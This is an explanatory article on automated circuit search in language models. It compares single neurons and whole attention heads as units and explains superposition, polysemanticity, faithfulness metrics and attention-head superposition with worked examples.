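# Neurons and attention heads as units for automated circuit search

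## What is circuit search, and what can serve as a component?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that examines the inside of a neural network to find out how it computes its outputs. Circuit search is one of its main methods. A researcher picks a single behaviour of a language model, such as writing "are" rather than "is" after a plural subject, and looks for the small part of the network, called a circuit, that produces it. Researchers first did this by hand, one experiment at a time, but since about 2023 they have increasingly automated the work.

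*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) divides circuit search into three steps. Researchers first choose a behaviour, prompts that bring it out and a number that measures it. They then decide which parts to divide the network into. Finally, they repeatedly disable parts or connections and discard those that make little difference. Their program, ACDC, automates only the last step. On GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model that OpenAI released in 2019, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 connections for one task, all of which earlier manual work had already found.

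The researcher still chooses which parts to search over, and the search can only return those parts. Two obvious choices are the single neuron and the whole attention head. Both are parts of the transformer, the architecture behind most current language models.

### Inside a transformer

A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector, a list of numbers, for each token. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block followed by an MLP (a multilayer perceptron), and each block adds its output to the vector instead of overwriting it. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write this as a running sum:

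r(i) = r(i−1) + a(i) + m(i)

Here r(i) is the vector after layer i, a(i) is the attention output and m(i) is the MLP output. The running sum is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own and lets any later block read what any earlier block wrote. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the stream into one score, called a logit, for each possible next token. A higher logit means a higher probability.

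An attention block consists of several heads that run in parallel. At each position in the text, a head assigns weights to that position and the ones before it, combines information from them according to the weights, and adds the result to the stream at the current position. Attention heads therefore move information from one token to another. Elhage and colleagues show that a layer's heads, which textbooks usually present as one joint computation, can be written as a sum of separate contributions, one per head. This formally justifies treating a single head as a component.

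The MLP cannot look at other positions. It transforms the vector at each position on its own.

### Neurons and MLP output coordinates

The original transformer MLP widens the vector with one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry, and shrinks the result back with a second matrix. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tested versions in which two widened copies of the vector multiply each other. One of them, SwiGLU, became the norm in large model families such as PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen. If x is the vector that enters, a gated MLP of this kind computes:

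h = Swish(xG) ⊙ (xU)

m = hD

G, U and D are the gate, up-projection and down-projection matrices, and ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. Swish is a smooth function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and maps large negative ones close to zero. The hidden vector h is longer than x, while m has the same length as x so that it can be added back to the stream. In Shazeer's experiments, the stream had 768 entries and h had 2,048.

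A neuron is one entry of h, and an MLP output coordinate is one entry of m. They are easy to confuse but behave differently. Each neuron adds a fixed direction to the stream, scaled by its activation, whereas each output coordinate sums contributions from every neuron in the layer. For example, if the stream has two coordinates and the MLP has three neurons, of which only one is active, with a value of 2 and the row (0.6, −0.8) in D, then the output m is (1.2, −1.6). The single active neuron changes both output coordinates.

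A privileged basis is a set of coordinates that the architecture treats specially, typically because a nonlinear function acts on each coordinate separately (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022, *Toy Models of Superposition*). For example, the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, turns the vector (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate (1, −1) by 45 degrees, we get (√2, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). Rotating the hidden layer of an MLP therefore changes what the model computes, so the layer's axes matter to the computation.

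The same test shows that the residual stream's coordinates are arbitrary. If we rotate everything the blocks write to the stream and undo the rotation wherever a block reads from it, the model computes exactly the same function with different numbers in every coordinate. Since m goes straight into the stream, its coordinates are also arbitrary. The vectors inside an attention head have no privileged basis either. Elhage and colleagues listed only tokens, attention patterns and MLP activations as having one.

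This is a reason to consider neurons as units, but it doesn't guarantee that they are good ones. A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, usually thought of as a direction in the space of activations. A privileged basis gives features a reason to line up with neurons, but often they don't. The stream's coordinates, in turn, aren't completely arbitrary in practice. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, studied a model with 200 million parameters and found that 20 to 60 of the stream's 1,280 coordinates had extreme values in a typical layer. They then trained models with random rotations between the stream and the layers. These models worked equally well, and the extreme values disappeared from the stream, so models don't seem to need them. The researchers tentatively attributed the extreme values to Adam, a training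 algorithm that rescales its updates coordinate by coordinate.

Some papers don't distinguish between the two kinds of coordinate. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) uses "neuron" for any coordinate direction, whether or not a nonlinearity comes before it. Arora and colleagues point out that earlier comparisons had tested MLP output coordinates against learned features, which are units that a second network, such as a sparse autoencoder or a transcoder, extracts from a model's activations. Anyone who reads that neurons did badly therefore has to check which vector the experimenters took them from.

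### The model as a graph

To search for a circuit, a researcher represents the model as a graph whose nodes are units of computation and whose edges are paths of influence from one unit to another. Because the residual stream is a sum, a node's output reaches every later node directly. *MechRL* (2026) turns GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads and 12 MLPs into a graph with roughly 32,000 edges. There are so many because each head takes three inputs from the stream, two that set its attention weights and one that supplies the content it moves.

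A circuit is a subgraph of a model that is enough to produce a given behaviour. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) reports one of the best-known examples, a set of 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small. It treats the same head at two token positions as two different nodes, as some later researchers also do. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, allows both architectural components and features as nodes, so the definition of a circuit does not settle what a unit should be.

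The granularity of a search is the size of its units. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025) presents one method that covers whole transformer blocks, heads and MLP blocks, and single neurons. Smaller units make the graph much larger. The five models that Li and Subramani (2026) studied in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* have between 234 and 1,188 nodes when the units are heads and MLP blocks, and between 229,376 and 350,208 when the units are neurons.

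### Three standard tasks

Researchers compare search methods on a few small tasks with clear right answers. Three come up again and again.

| Task | Example prompt | Correct continuation | Usual measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | "The athlete that the managers like" | "does", not "do" | Logit difference |
| Indirect object identification (IOI) | "After Mary and John sat down in the café, John handed a drink to" | "Mary", not "John" | Logit difference |
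| Greater-than | "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" | Any ending above 32 | Probability difference |

The logit difference is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the wrong one. In the agreement example, the plural "managers" comes between the singular subject and its verb, so a model that matched the verb to the nearest noun would fail. Wang and colleagues measured an average logit difference of 3.56 for GPT-2 small on IOI, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

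The greater-than task has many right answers, so in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) added the probabilities of all the years after the start year and subtracted those of the other years. GPT-2 small scored 81.7% on a scale from −100% to 100%.

Each task also comes with altered prompts that remove or reverse the relevant information. For agreement, the experimenter changes the subject from singular to plural or vice versa. For IOI, three unrelated names replace the original two. For greater-than, the start year ends in 01, so almost any ending for the later year is valid.

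### Ablation, faithfulness and completeness

Ablation means overwriting a unit's activation to see what the model does without it. Suppose a neuron's activation is 7 on the prompt under study, 5 on average over the dataset, and 4 on an altered prompt. Zero ablation sets it to 0, mean ablation to 5, and resample ablation to 4.

Wang and colleagues found that setting a unit's output to zero gave noisy results, perhaps because later parts of the model rely on the unit's average value as a constant offset. The other two methods keep the model closer to its normal state. They delete the information that varies across the data and preserve whatever stays constant, as *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains.

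The choice of data is therefore part of the experiment. In every IOI sentence, one name occurs twice, and this repetition is the clue to the answer. Averaging over IOI sentences would preserve the clue, so Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three different names. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) gives another example, in which swapping Angela Merkel for Joe Biden in a prompt reveals the parts that distinguish the two people but misses any that only represent the person as a political leader.

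Two metrics summarise how good a circuit is. M is the whole model, C is the circuit, and ∅ is the model with every node ablated. The score of each is its average logit difference, or another measure that suits the task.

Faithfulness = [score(C) − score(∅)] / [score(M) − score(∅)]

Completeness = [score(M without C) − score(∅)] / [score(M) − score(∅)]

To get score(C), the experimenter ablates everything outside the circuit. Suppose the logit difference is 4 for the full model, 0 with everything ablated, and 3 for the circuit alone. Faithfulness is then 3/4, or 0.75. To measure completeness, the experimenter ablates the circuit and leaves the rest intact. If a logit difference of 1 remains, completeness is 1/4, or 0.25. Despite the name, lower completeness is better, because ablating a perfect circuit would remove the whole logit difference.

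One score cannot replace the other. If a model contains two copies of a mechanism, a circuit with one copy can have a faithfulness near 1 while the rest of the model still performs the task well. Wang and colleagues found a similar case, in which "backup" heads copy the right name to the output only when the heads that normally do so are disabled.

On the greater-than task, Hanna and colleagues' circuit kept 89.5% of the model's probability difference (a plain ratio, with no baseline subtracted). When they corrupted the circuit and left the rest of the model intact, the measure fell to −36.6%, meaning the model assigned more probability to impossible years than to possible ones.

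Researchers commonly take the smallest circuit that reaches a faithfulness of about 0.8, according to *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026). Faithfulness scores can also fall outside the range from 0 to 1. *CircuitKIT* (2026), which presents a software toolkit, reports a score of −0.35 for a neuron-level IOI circuit, even though the circuit kept 70% of the units. With the other units set to zero (zero ablation), the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the correct one.

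### What makes a good unit

A good unit for circuit search should meet three criteria. A few such units should be enough to account for a behaviour, because a list of thousands explains little. Ablating the units should confirm their estimated effects, since many searches rank units by an estimate. And a person should be able to say what each unit does.

A circuit can meet some of these demands but not others. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) describes an agreement circuit in Pythia-1B with 18 neurons and one attention head. Some neurons amplify the subject's number, the head carries it to the position before the verb, and other neurons make particular verb forms more or less likely. The circuit is short and easy to follow, and it shows that neurons and heads can be components of the same circuit. But the paper makes clear that it is not the whole mechanism,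 because another head and some neurons that respond to prepositions also carry part of the signal.

Li and Subramani found a different tradeoff, between how consistently a circuit recurs and how specific it is to its task. They built a circuit for each example of a task and measured how much of it recurred in at least half of the examples. With heads and MLP blocks as units, the typical figure was 78% or 89%, depending on the scoring method. Yet ablating a task's own circuit lowered performance on that task by only 0.7 to 5.4 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit did. These components mattered to nearly every task, so identifying them reveals little about how the model does any one task. Neuron circuits were much more specific to their task, but only about 4% of a typical example's circuit recurred.

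Measuring faithfulness doesn't show whether a unit can be described plainly, so Marks and colleagues also asked people to rate units for interpretability. When a unit is hard to describe, the usual reason is that it is polysemantic, meaning it responds to several unrelated features. A monosemantic unit responds to just one.

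## Why do neurons respond to many unrelated inputs?

Researchers first noticed polysemantic neurons in image models. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) traces the earliest example to a 2016 paper by Nguyen and colleagues. In 2017, Olah and colleagues described a neuron that responded to two types of animal face and to car bodies, and concluded that "neurons are not necessarily the right semantic units for understanding neural nets". *Zoom In* (2020), an essay by Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, made such neurons a well-known obstacle to interpretability.

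The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this in *Toy Models of Superposition*, using networks small enough to examine completely.

### A model with too little room

The input to the toy model is a list x of n numbers, one per feature. Each feature is 0 with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The model squeezes the n features into m hidden values, where m is smaller than n, and then tries to rebuild the original list:

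h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column Wᵢ of the matrix W is the direction that represents feature i, and b is a list of adjustable constants. Training minimises the squared error, weighted by an importance Iᵢ for each feature:

L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

Importance represents how much a feature would help a real model with its task. Sparsity reflects that most features are absent from most inputs, just as few words in a text refer to Martin Luther King.

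If we remove the ReLU, the loss behaves roughly like this:

L ~ Σᵢ Iᵢ (1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ (Wⱼ · Wᵢ)²

The first sum shrinks as the model represents more features. The second sum is interference, the error caused when one active feature changes the readout of another. In a linear model, representing extra features beyond m always increases the second sum by at least as much as it reduces the first, so the model keeps only the m most important features.

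The ReLU reduces interference between features by setting negative readouts to zero. If only one feature is active and it leaks only negative values into the other readouts, the ReLU removes all the interference. A negative bias b can also remove small positive leaks, though it weakens the true signal.

### Three features in two neurons

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the theory, work through three features in two dimensions. The directions lie 120 degrees apart:

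A = (1, 0)

B = (−0.5, 0.87)

C = (−0.5, −0.87)

We can treat the two hidden values as neurons that can be positive or negative, like those in a gated MLP. If only B is active, with a value of 1, the neurons hold (−0.5, 0.87). The model reads out each feature by taking the dot product of that vector with the feature's direction, which gives −0.5 for A, 1 for B and −0.5 for C. The ReLU sets the two negative numbers to zero, so the model recovers B exactly.

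If every feature has importance 1, the linear loss above is 1.5 for this triangle (six ordered pairs, each with a squared overlap of 0.25). Dropping one feature and storing the other two at right angles reduces the loss to 1, so a linear model does that. With the ReLU and only one active feature, the triangle has zero loss, while dropping a feature still gives a loss of 1 whenever that feature appears.

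The triangle works poorly when features occur together. If B and C are both active, each reads out at 0.5 instead of 1. If all three are equally active, their directions cancel and both neurons output 0, as they would for an empty input, so no decoder could tell the two cases apart.

Now suppose a researcher searches for the circuit that detects B, using zero ablation and the readout of B as the measure.

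| Neurons left intact | Readout of A | Readout of B | Readout of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Neuron 1 only | −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Neuron 2 only | 0 | 0.75 | −0.75 |

Ablating neuron 2 lowers B's readout from 1 to 0.25 and raises C's from −0.5 to 0.25, so the two readouts are equal and no longer distinguish B from C. Ablating neuron 1 lowers B's readout to 0.75. Neither neuron alone reaches the usual faithfulness target of about 0.8, so the search keeps both.

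But those two neurons are the whole layer. Feature A depends on neuron 1 and C depends on both neurons, so ablating the B circuit would also destroy A and C. A search for the "C circuit" would return the same two neurons, because B and C differ only in the sign of neuron 2, and a list of neurons doesn't record signs.

A search could instead measure the readout of B minus the readout of C. This difference is 1.5 for both the full model and neuron 2 alone, so the search would discard neuron 1. The circuit would be smaller, but the remaining neuron would still be used for C as much as for B.

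The hidden layer of this toy model has no privileged basis, so its axes are arbitrary. But rotating them wouldn't help, because two axes can't line up with three directions. Some researchers therefore search for the directions themselves, using tools such as sparse autoencoders.

Elhage and colleagues also measure how much room each feature gets. They define its dimensionality as

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²

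where Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ scaled to length 1. In the triangle this is 1/(1 + 0.25 + 0.25), or two thirds of a dimension per feature, which adds up to the two dimensions available. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) calls the same quantity capacity and shows that the total can never exceed the number of dimensions. Once the space is full, a model can only give one feature more room by giving others less.

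### When sharing pays

Shi and colleagues calculate how sparsity affects the error when two features share one neuron, one as a positive value and the other as a negative value. Each feature is present with probability p, independently of the other. The model makes a mistake only when both are present, so the expected error is 2p². If the neuron represented only one feature, the expected error would be p. Sharing is better whenever p is below one half, and at p = 0.01 it reduces the error by a factor of 50.

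Trained models behave this way. When Elhage and colleagues gave a model five features of varying importance and two dimensions, it stored only the two most important features when all features were usually active. At 80% sparsity it stored four, in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. They also trained models with two features and one dimension, varying the second feature's importance from a tenth to ten times that of the first. Depending on that importance and on sparsity, the model dropped the second feature, stored it in superposition or devoted the dimension to it alone, with abrupt changes between these outcomes. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) finds a range of conditions in which features overlap and some go unrepresented even when all are equally important.

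These models have arbitrary hidden axes, so they can't show when an individual neuron becomes polysemantic. Elhage and colleagues therefore added a ReLU to the hidden layer. They used ten features and five neurons, with each feature three quarters as important as the one before it. The table describes the best of 1,000 trained models at each level of sparsity.

| Chance that a feature is active | How the five neurons divide the features |
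|---|---|
| 50% or more | Each neuron represents one feature |
| 20–50% | Three neurons represent one feature each, and two share three more |
| About 15% | Two neurons represent one feature each, and three share five more |
| 5–8% | All five neurons are polysemantic and share eight features |
| 4% or less | Each feature corresponds to a pair of neurons |

Monosemantic and polysemantic neurons can therefore exist in the same layer, with the most important features most likely to have their own neuron. The exact patterns may not carry over to real networks. This toy model doesn't need its hidden ReLU and bypasses it where possible, which Elhage and colleagues regard as a significant weakness.

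Real features also tend to occur in groups, which affects how harmful sharing is. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) shows that when features are correlated, a model can arrange them so that interference strengthens each readout instead of corrupting it, and the model doesn't have to filter it out.

### Polysemanticity without a shortage of neurons

A neuron can also become polysemantic by accident. In *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2024) studied networks with at least as many neurons as features. Because the weights are random before training, the same neuron may happen to correlate slightly better than the others with both "dog" and "airplane". Training then strengthens both connections.

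In one model, neurons come to respond to unrelated inputs because of a penalty on large activations. The penalty pulls every weight towards zero by the same amount, while the benefit of representing a feature pushes each weight up in proportion to its size. Large weights therefore grow and small ones vanish, until each feature is represented by only one neuron. If two features end up on the same neuron with opposite signs, the ReLU at the output prevents them from interfering with each other, so training does not move them to different neurons.

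An earlier report on the same work, *Incidental polysemanticity*, estimates how many neurons become polysemantic by chance. With n features and m neurons, two given features start out on the same neuron with probability 1/m. There are about n²/2 pairs, and half of the collisions have opposite signs, so about n²/(4m) neurons should end up polysemantic. With 256 features, this is 64 neurons out of 256, or 4 out of 4,096. Experiments over this range matched the formula fairly well. A network would need roughly n² neurons to make such accidents rare.

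No training example in these experiments contained two features at once, so sharing a neuron had no downside for the model. One reader of the report predicted that the effect would mostly disappear if features often appeared together. The researchers replied that most unrelated features rarely appear together in practice, but agreed that the question needed testing.

Two other explanations also don't require a shortage of neurons. Shi and colleagues point out that if a network stores two features at right angles to each other, so that they don't overlap, but at 45 degrees to the neuron axes, both neurons respond to both features. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) argues that some apparent polysemanticity comes from words with several senses. A neuron that responds to "bank" in texts about rivers and in texts about money might seem to represent two concepts when it detects one word.

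According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much each of these causes contributes in a trained language model, so a neuron with several meanings is not proof of superposition. The cause matters less for circuit search, because the neuron that the search returns has other meanings whatever the cause. It matters more for choosing a remedy, because adding neurons reduces crowding much faster than it prevents accidental overlap.

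### Storing features and computing with them

The models so far only store features and read them back, but an MLP also has to compute new ones. Elhage and colleagues tested such computation with the absolute value function, which takes two neurons per feature if features don't share neurons, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). When the features were sparse, a trained network computed absolute values for more features than it had neurons. Some neurons pushed unrelated outputs up, others pushed them back down, and the final ReLU removed the remaining interference.

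A network needs far more neurons to compute with many features than to store them. Shi and colleagues describe a 2024 result by Adler and Shavit for features that are either present or absent, with only a few present at a time. Storing N such features takes a number of dimensions proportional to log N. But a fixed-depth network that can be set up to compute any task from certain families, where each task has N outputs, needs at least on the order of √(N log N) neurons. Ignoring constant factors, a million features would take about 20 dimensions for storage and at least about 4,500 neurons for computation. *Compressed Computation* (2025) infers from this gap that models probably face strong pressure to fit their computations into as few neurons as possible.

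In 2024, Hänni and colleagues proposed a way for a network to detect every pair of features that occur together, which shows why circuit search might be difficult. Each neuron connects to a random subset of the inputs and fires only if at least two of them are present. To find out whether two particular features are both present, a later layer averages all the neurons that connect to both. Other pairs also activate some of these neurons, but the average stays accurate if few features are active. Ablating any one neuron would barely change the answer, yet the circuit for a single pair includes many neurons, each of which also belongs to the circuits of other pairs.

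That design is theoretical, and researchers disagree about whether training produces anything similar. In 2025, Braun and colleagues trained a network with 50 neurons to apply a ReLU to 100 features. It did better than a network that handled 50 of them perfectly and ignored the rest, which looked like computation in superposition. Bhagat and colleagues later traced the advantage to an unintended mixing of the features in the training target. When they removed the mixing, the advantage disappeared.

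*Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) then got a positive result by changing the loss. With squared errors, the network again handled only half the features. Raising errors to the fourth power penalizes large errors more heavily, and with that loss the network handled all 100. Each feature used 5 to 7 neurons, and each neuron was shared by 10 to 12 features. When the researchers moved one feature's activation pattern onto another feature's neurons, the output switched to the second feature in every pair they tested. Even a perfect circuit for one of these features would therefore consist entirely of neurons that are each also used by about ten others.

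It is still unclear how far this applies to language models. *The Ball and the Box* (2026) warns that several mechanisms can explain why a layer has far fewer dimensions than features, so counting dimensions isn't enough to show that the layer computes in superposition.

Overlap also affects the connections between features. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) study connections that arise from superposition and don't reflect a useful computation. They consider these connections a central obstacle to moving from explanations of single prompts to circuits that hold across many prompts.

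### Evidence from language models

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) was the first detailed search for superposition among the neurons of real language models. The researchers studied seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For more than 100 features, they trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict from a handful of neurons whether the feature was present in the text. They used activations taken after the nonlinearity, so these are neurons in the strict sense. They limited each probe to k neurons and varied k to see whether a feature needed one neuron or several.

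Researchers looked in early layers for neurons that recognise two-word phrases such as "social security". Many neurons seemed to distinguish a phrase almost perfectly from its words appearing separately. But in a wider sample of text, the same neurons also responded to a huge variety of unrelated phrases. One neuron in the smallest model fired for both "prime factors" and "International Coven". Looking at its strongest activations would have been misleading, because in a sample of 10 billion tokens, 16 of the top 20 came from German words beginning with "Schönhe".

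The model can still identify the phrase by combining neurons. Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons in one layer that all responded to "social security" but otherwise responded to different things. Adding the three activations separated the phrase almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens they observed. This works well for phrases because only one two-word phrase can end at each position, so two phrases never occur together and interfere.

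In the middle layers, by contrast, the researchers found neurons that seemed to represent one broad property of a text, such as being in French or in the programming language Go. Setting one of these neurons to zero made the model worse at predicting text with that property and left its predictions on other text almost unchanged. In the smallest model, zeroing a French neuron raised the prediction loss on French text by 8%. In the largest model, which has over 40 times as many neurons, the increase was 0.2%.

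Both findings have limits. The evidence that superposition is concentrated in the first quarter of the layers is partly suggestive, indirect evidence from the weights. Neurons there tend to have large input weights and strongly negative biases, which is how toy models filter out interference. Needing several neurons also doesn't prove superposition, since a model might represent "living female footballer" with one neuron each for living, female and football. The French neuron might also respond to something so rare that no sample included it. Gurnee and colleagues say they can't prove that any neuron is monosemantic.

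The concentration in early layers may not be a general rule. *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (2025) measured more polysemanticity in a later layer of an image network than in an earlier one. In *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) used language-model agents to sort the texts that most activate a neuron into distinct meanings. They counted about 4.5 to 5.5 meanings per neuron in Llama 3.1 8B and 2.2 to 2.5 in the smaller Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B, with no consistent trend across the four layers sampled in each model. These counts are rough because they depend on how finely the agents separate meanings and are based on strong activations, which can hide a neuron's other meanings, as the German example showed.

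## Are whole attention heads better units than neurons?

If neurons are unreliable units, a search could use attention heads instead. Many circuit studies have done so for practical reasons. GPT-2 small has only 144 heads, compared with tens of thousands of neurons, and a researcher can see directly where each head gets its information. But many heads have several unrelated functions, and several heads may share a single function.

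### The case for heads

O'Neill and Bui (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models*, give the standard formula for a head. With the head's share of the output matrix included, it looks like this:

score(i, j) = (xᵢW_Q) · (xⱼW_K) / √d

output(i) = Σⱼ A(i, j) xⱼW_V W_O

Here xᵢ is the vector at the current position, called the query position, and xⱼ is the vector at that position or an earlier one, called the key position. The number d is the length of the head's internal vectors. A softmax turns the scores into positive weights A(i, j) that add up to 1. The query and key matrices, W_Q and W_K, determine where the head attends, and the value and output matrices, W_V and W_O, determine what it copies from there.

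Researchers can make a first guess at what a head does by looking at its attention weights, whereas a neuron's activation alone doesn't give them enough to do this. Each head also adds a separate term to the residual stream, so researchers can measure or ablate its output on its own.

The IOI circuit is the best example of what heads can explain. Wang and colleagues sorted its heads into groups with distinct roles, shown here for the earlier example in which John gives Mary a drink:

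- Duplicate-token heads and induction heads detect that "John" has appeared before.
- S-inhibition heads carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it makes later heads attend less to "John".
- Name mover heads attend to "Mary" and raise its logit.

An induction head continues a repeated sequence. If "Harry Potter" appeared earlier in a text, then at the next "Harry" the head attends to "Potter" and makes the model more likely to predict it next.

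Automated methods recover much of this circuit. Wang and colleagues had already identified every head that Conmy and colleagues' program, ACDC, kept for IOI. O'Neill and Bui's method, which looks for patterns in head outputs that occur only when the model performs the task, typically takes less than 15 seconds on GPT-2 small. But agreement with the earlier circuit can't show that heads are the right units, since Wang and colleagues also built their circuit from heads.

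Wang and colleagues knew that the early heads in this circuit send a signal about the position of the repeated name, but they didn't know what the signal represents. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, found that it represents whether the repeated name came before or after "and" in a phrase like "Mary and John".

To test this, they took the early heads' outputs from altered prompts and inserted them into the original run. The altered prompts had different names and extra filler text, but kept the repeated name on the same side of "and". The model retained 93% of its logit difference, relative to zero ablation. When the only change was replacing "and" with "alongside", it retained 43%. The map of the heads had correctly identified which heads pass information to each other, but not what that information was.

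### One head, several jobs

Researchers usually name a head after its behaviour on one narrow task. A study of a four-layer transformer with no MLPs shows why these names can mislead. The researchers sorted about 5 million of one head's attention patterns, taken from 5,000 training prompts, by type. The head often attended to the previous few tokens. Sometimes it acted as an induction head, and in code it often attended from one indented line to an earlier line with a larger indent. Many patterns fitted none of the categories.

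The researchers then wrote prompts for three of the behaviours. They disabled the head at one position at a time by forcing it to attend only to the token that marks the beginning of the text. The table gives the results at the position where each behaviour occurs.

| Behaviour | Prompts | Correct top prediction, before and after | Mean probability of the correct token, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
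| Induction | 120 | 93% → 25% | 0.28 → 0.09 |
| Attending to a larger indent | 50 | 100% → 4% | 0.55 → 0.11 |
| Attending to previous tokens | 50 | 100% → 80% | 0.87 → 0.40 |

Disabling the head elsewhere in the same prompts made little difference. A search could therefore separate some of these jobs by treating the head at each token position as a separate node, but a search with one node per head would merge them.

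Kissane and colleagues looked for the same problem in all 144 heads of GPT-2 small. They trained a sparse autoencoder on each attention layer's output to rewrite that output as a sum of a few learned features. They estimated how much of each feature came from each head. A feature's direction has one section per head, and a head's share is the length of its section divided by the sum of all the sections' lengths.

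For each head, one of the researchers read the ten features with the largest shares. All ten were closely related in only 14 heads, which suggests that about 90% of the heads do at least two different things. The estimate depends on human judgement and a small sample of features per head, so even those 14 may not be monosemantic.

They confirmed one case, head 10.2 (layer 10, head 2, counting from zero), without using learned features. The head's top features had suggested that it copies digits from earlier in the text and also helps complete web addresses. On test prompts for each task, ablating this head hurt predictions more than ablating any other head in layer 10.

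Even heads with well-known roles can have other roles. Successor heads, which Gould and colleagues described, turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" and "1" into "2". *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the same heads also take part in forming acronyms, copying, and comparing numbers.

One head in Claude Haiku 3.5, a language model made by Anthropic, is an especially clear example of a head with several behaviours. Earlier work had found that it helps measure the width of a line of text by attending from one newline to the previous one. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) examined the head on a broad sample of text and found two more behaviours. It connects the two tokens that make up a year, such as "1" and "776", and the pieces of long words, such as "interpret" and "ability". The head's queries,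 keys and outputs each formed three separate clusters, one per behaviour. Few of the examples they looked at fell outside these three behaviours.

A neuron can only write multiples of one direction, so if it is polysemantic, later parts of the model need other neurons to tell its meanings apart. A head in GPT-2 small can write in 64 independent directions, so it could write information about years in one direction and newlines in another, and later layers could read each separately. Luger and colleagues point out that a head can therefore be polysemantic without superposition. *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (2024) suggests that a head might even recognise more concepts than it has dimensions, if it encodes each concept as a combination of a few directions.

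This makes a polysemantic head easier for the model to use, but it doesn't help a search that keeps or ablates the whole head. If the search returns the Haiku head for a task about dates, the circuit also includes the head's computations for newlines and long words.

### One job, several heads

The opposite problem is attention superposition, in which a model spreads one job across several heads, each of which may also contribute to other jobs. Anthropic's researchers first studied it in small one-layer transformers, in *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023). They trained the models on rules called skip-trigrams, such as these two:

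- If 0 appeared earlier and the current token is 1, predict 4.
- If 0 appeared earlier and the current token is 2, predict 5.

One head that attends to 0 can't implement both rules. The current token affects how strongly the head attends to 0, but what the head copies depends only on 0, so the head pushes towards the same answer in both cases. When the researchers trained models on more such rules than the models had heads, each rule ended up spread over at least two heads.

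Two months later, *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023) explained how a two-head version can solve the task. One head attends to the current token and predicts the answer as if 0 had appeared. If 0 is present, the second head attends to it and writes nothing. Otherwise, it attends to the current token and writes the exact opposite of the first head's output, cancelling the prediction. Two heads are enough for a large number of such rules, so the researchers had been wrong to think the original models had run out of heads, and they were no longer certain that "superposition" was the right word.

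*An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* describes a different task, in which the answer depends on two earlier tokens. The model's two heads learned nearly opposite preference orders. The first head attends to 2 if it is present, otherwise to 3, then 4, then 1. The second prefers 1, then 4, 3 and 2. If the text contains 3 and 4, the first head attends to 3 and raises the logits of several answers that involve 3, while the second does the same for 4. Only the answer for the pair (3, 4) gets a boost from both. Two heads weren't necessary here either, because a single head with at least four dimensions could solve the task.

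A third model, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), is closer to the toy models of neuron superposition. The researchers created five artificial attention jobs, each with its own attention pattern and output weights, and trained a model to compress them into two heads. The jobs formed a geometry much like that of features represented in too few dimensions, but generally only when the output weights were sparse. The researchers supplied the attention patterns, so the model didn't have to learn where to attend.

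Evidence from real language models is mostly indirect. In *Progress on Attention* (2025), Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained 100,000 features to imitate an attention layer of an 18-layer model. Each feature could use its own mixture of the layer's attention patterns. When the researchers limited each feature to a single head, the imitation usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy. These features were also harder to interpret and often connected tokens that seemed unrelated. The researchers said the results moderately increased their belief in attention superposition.

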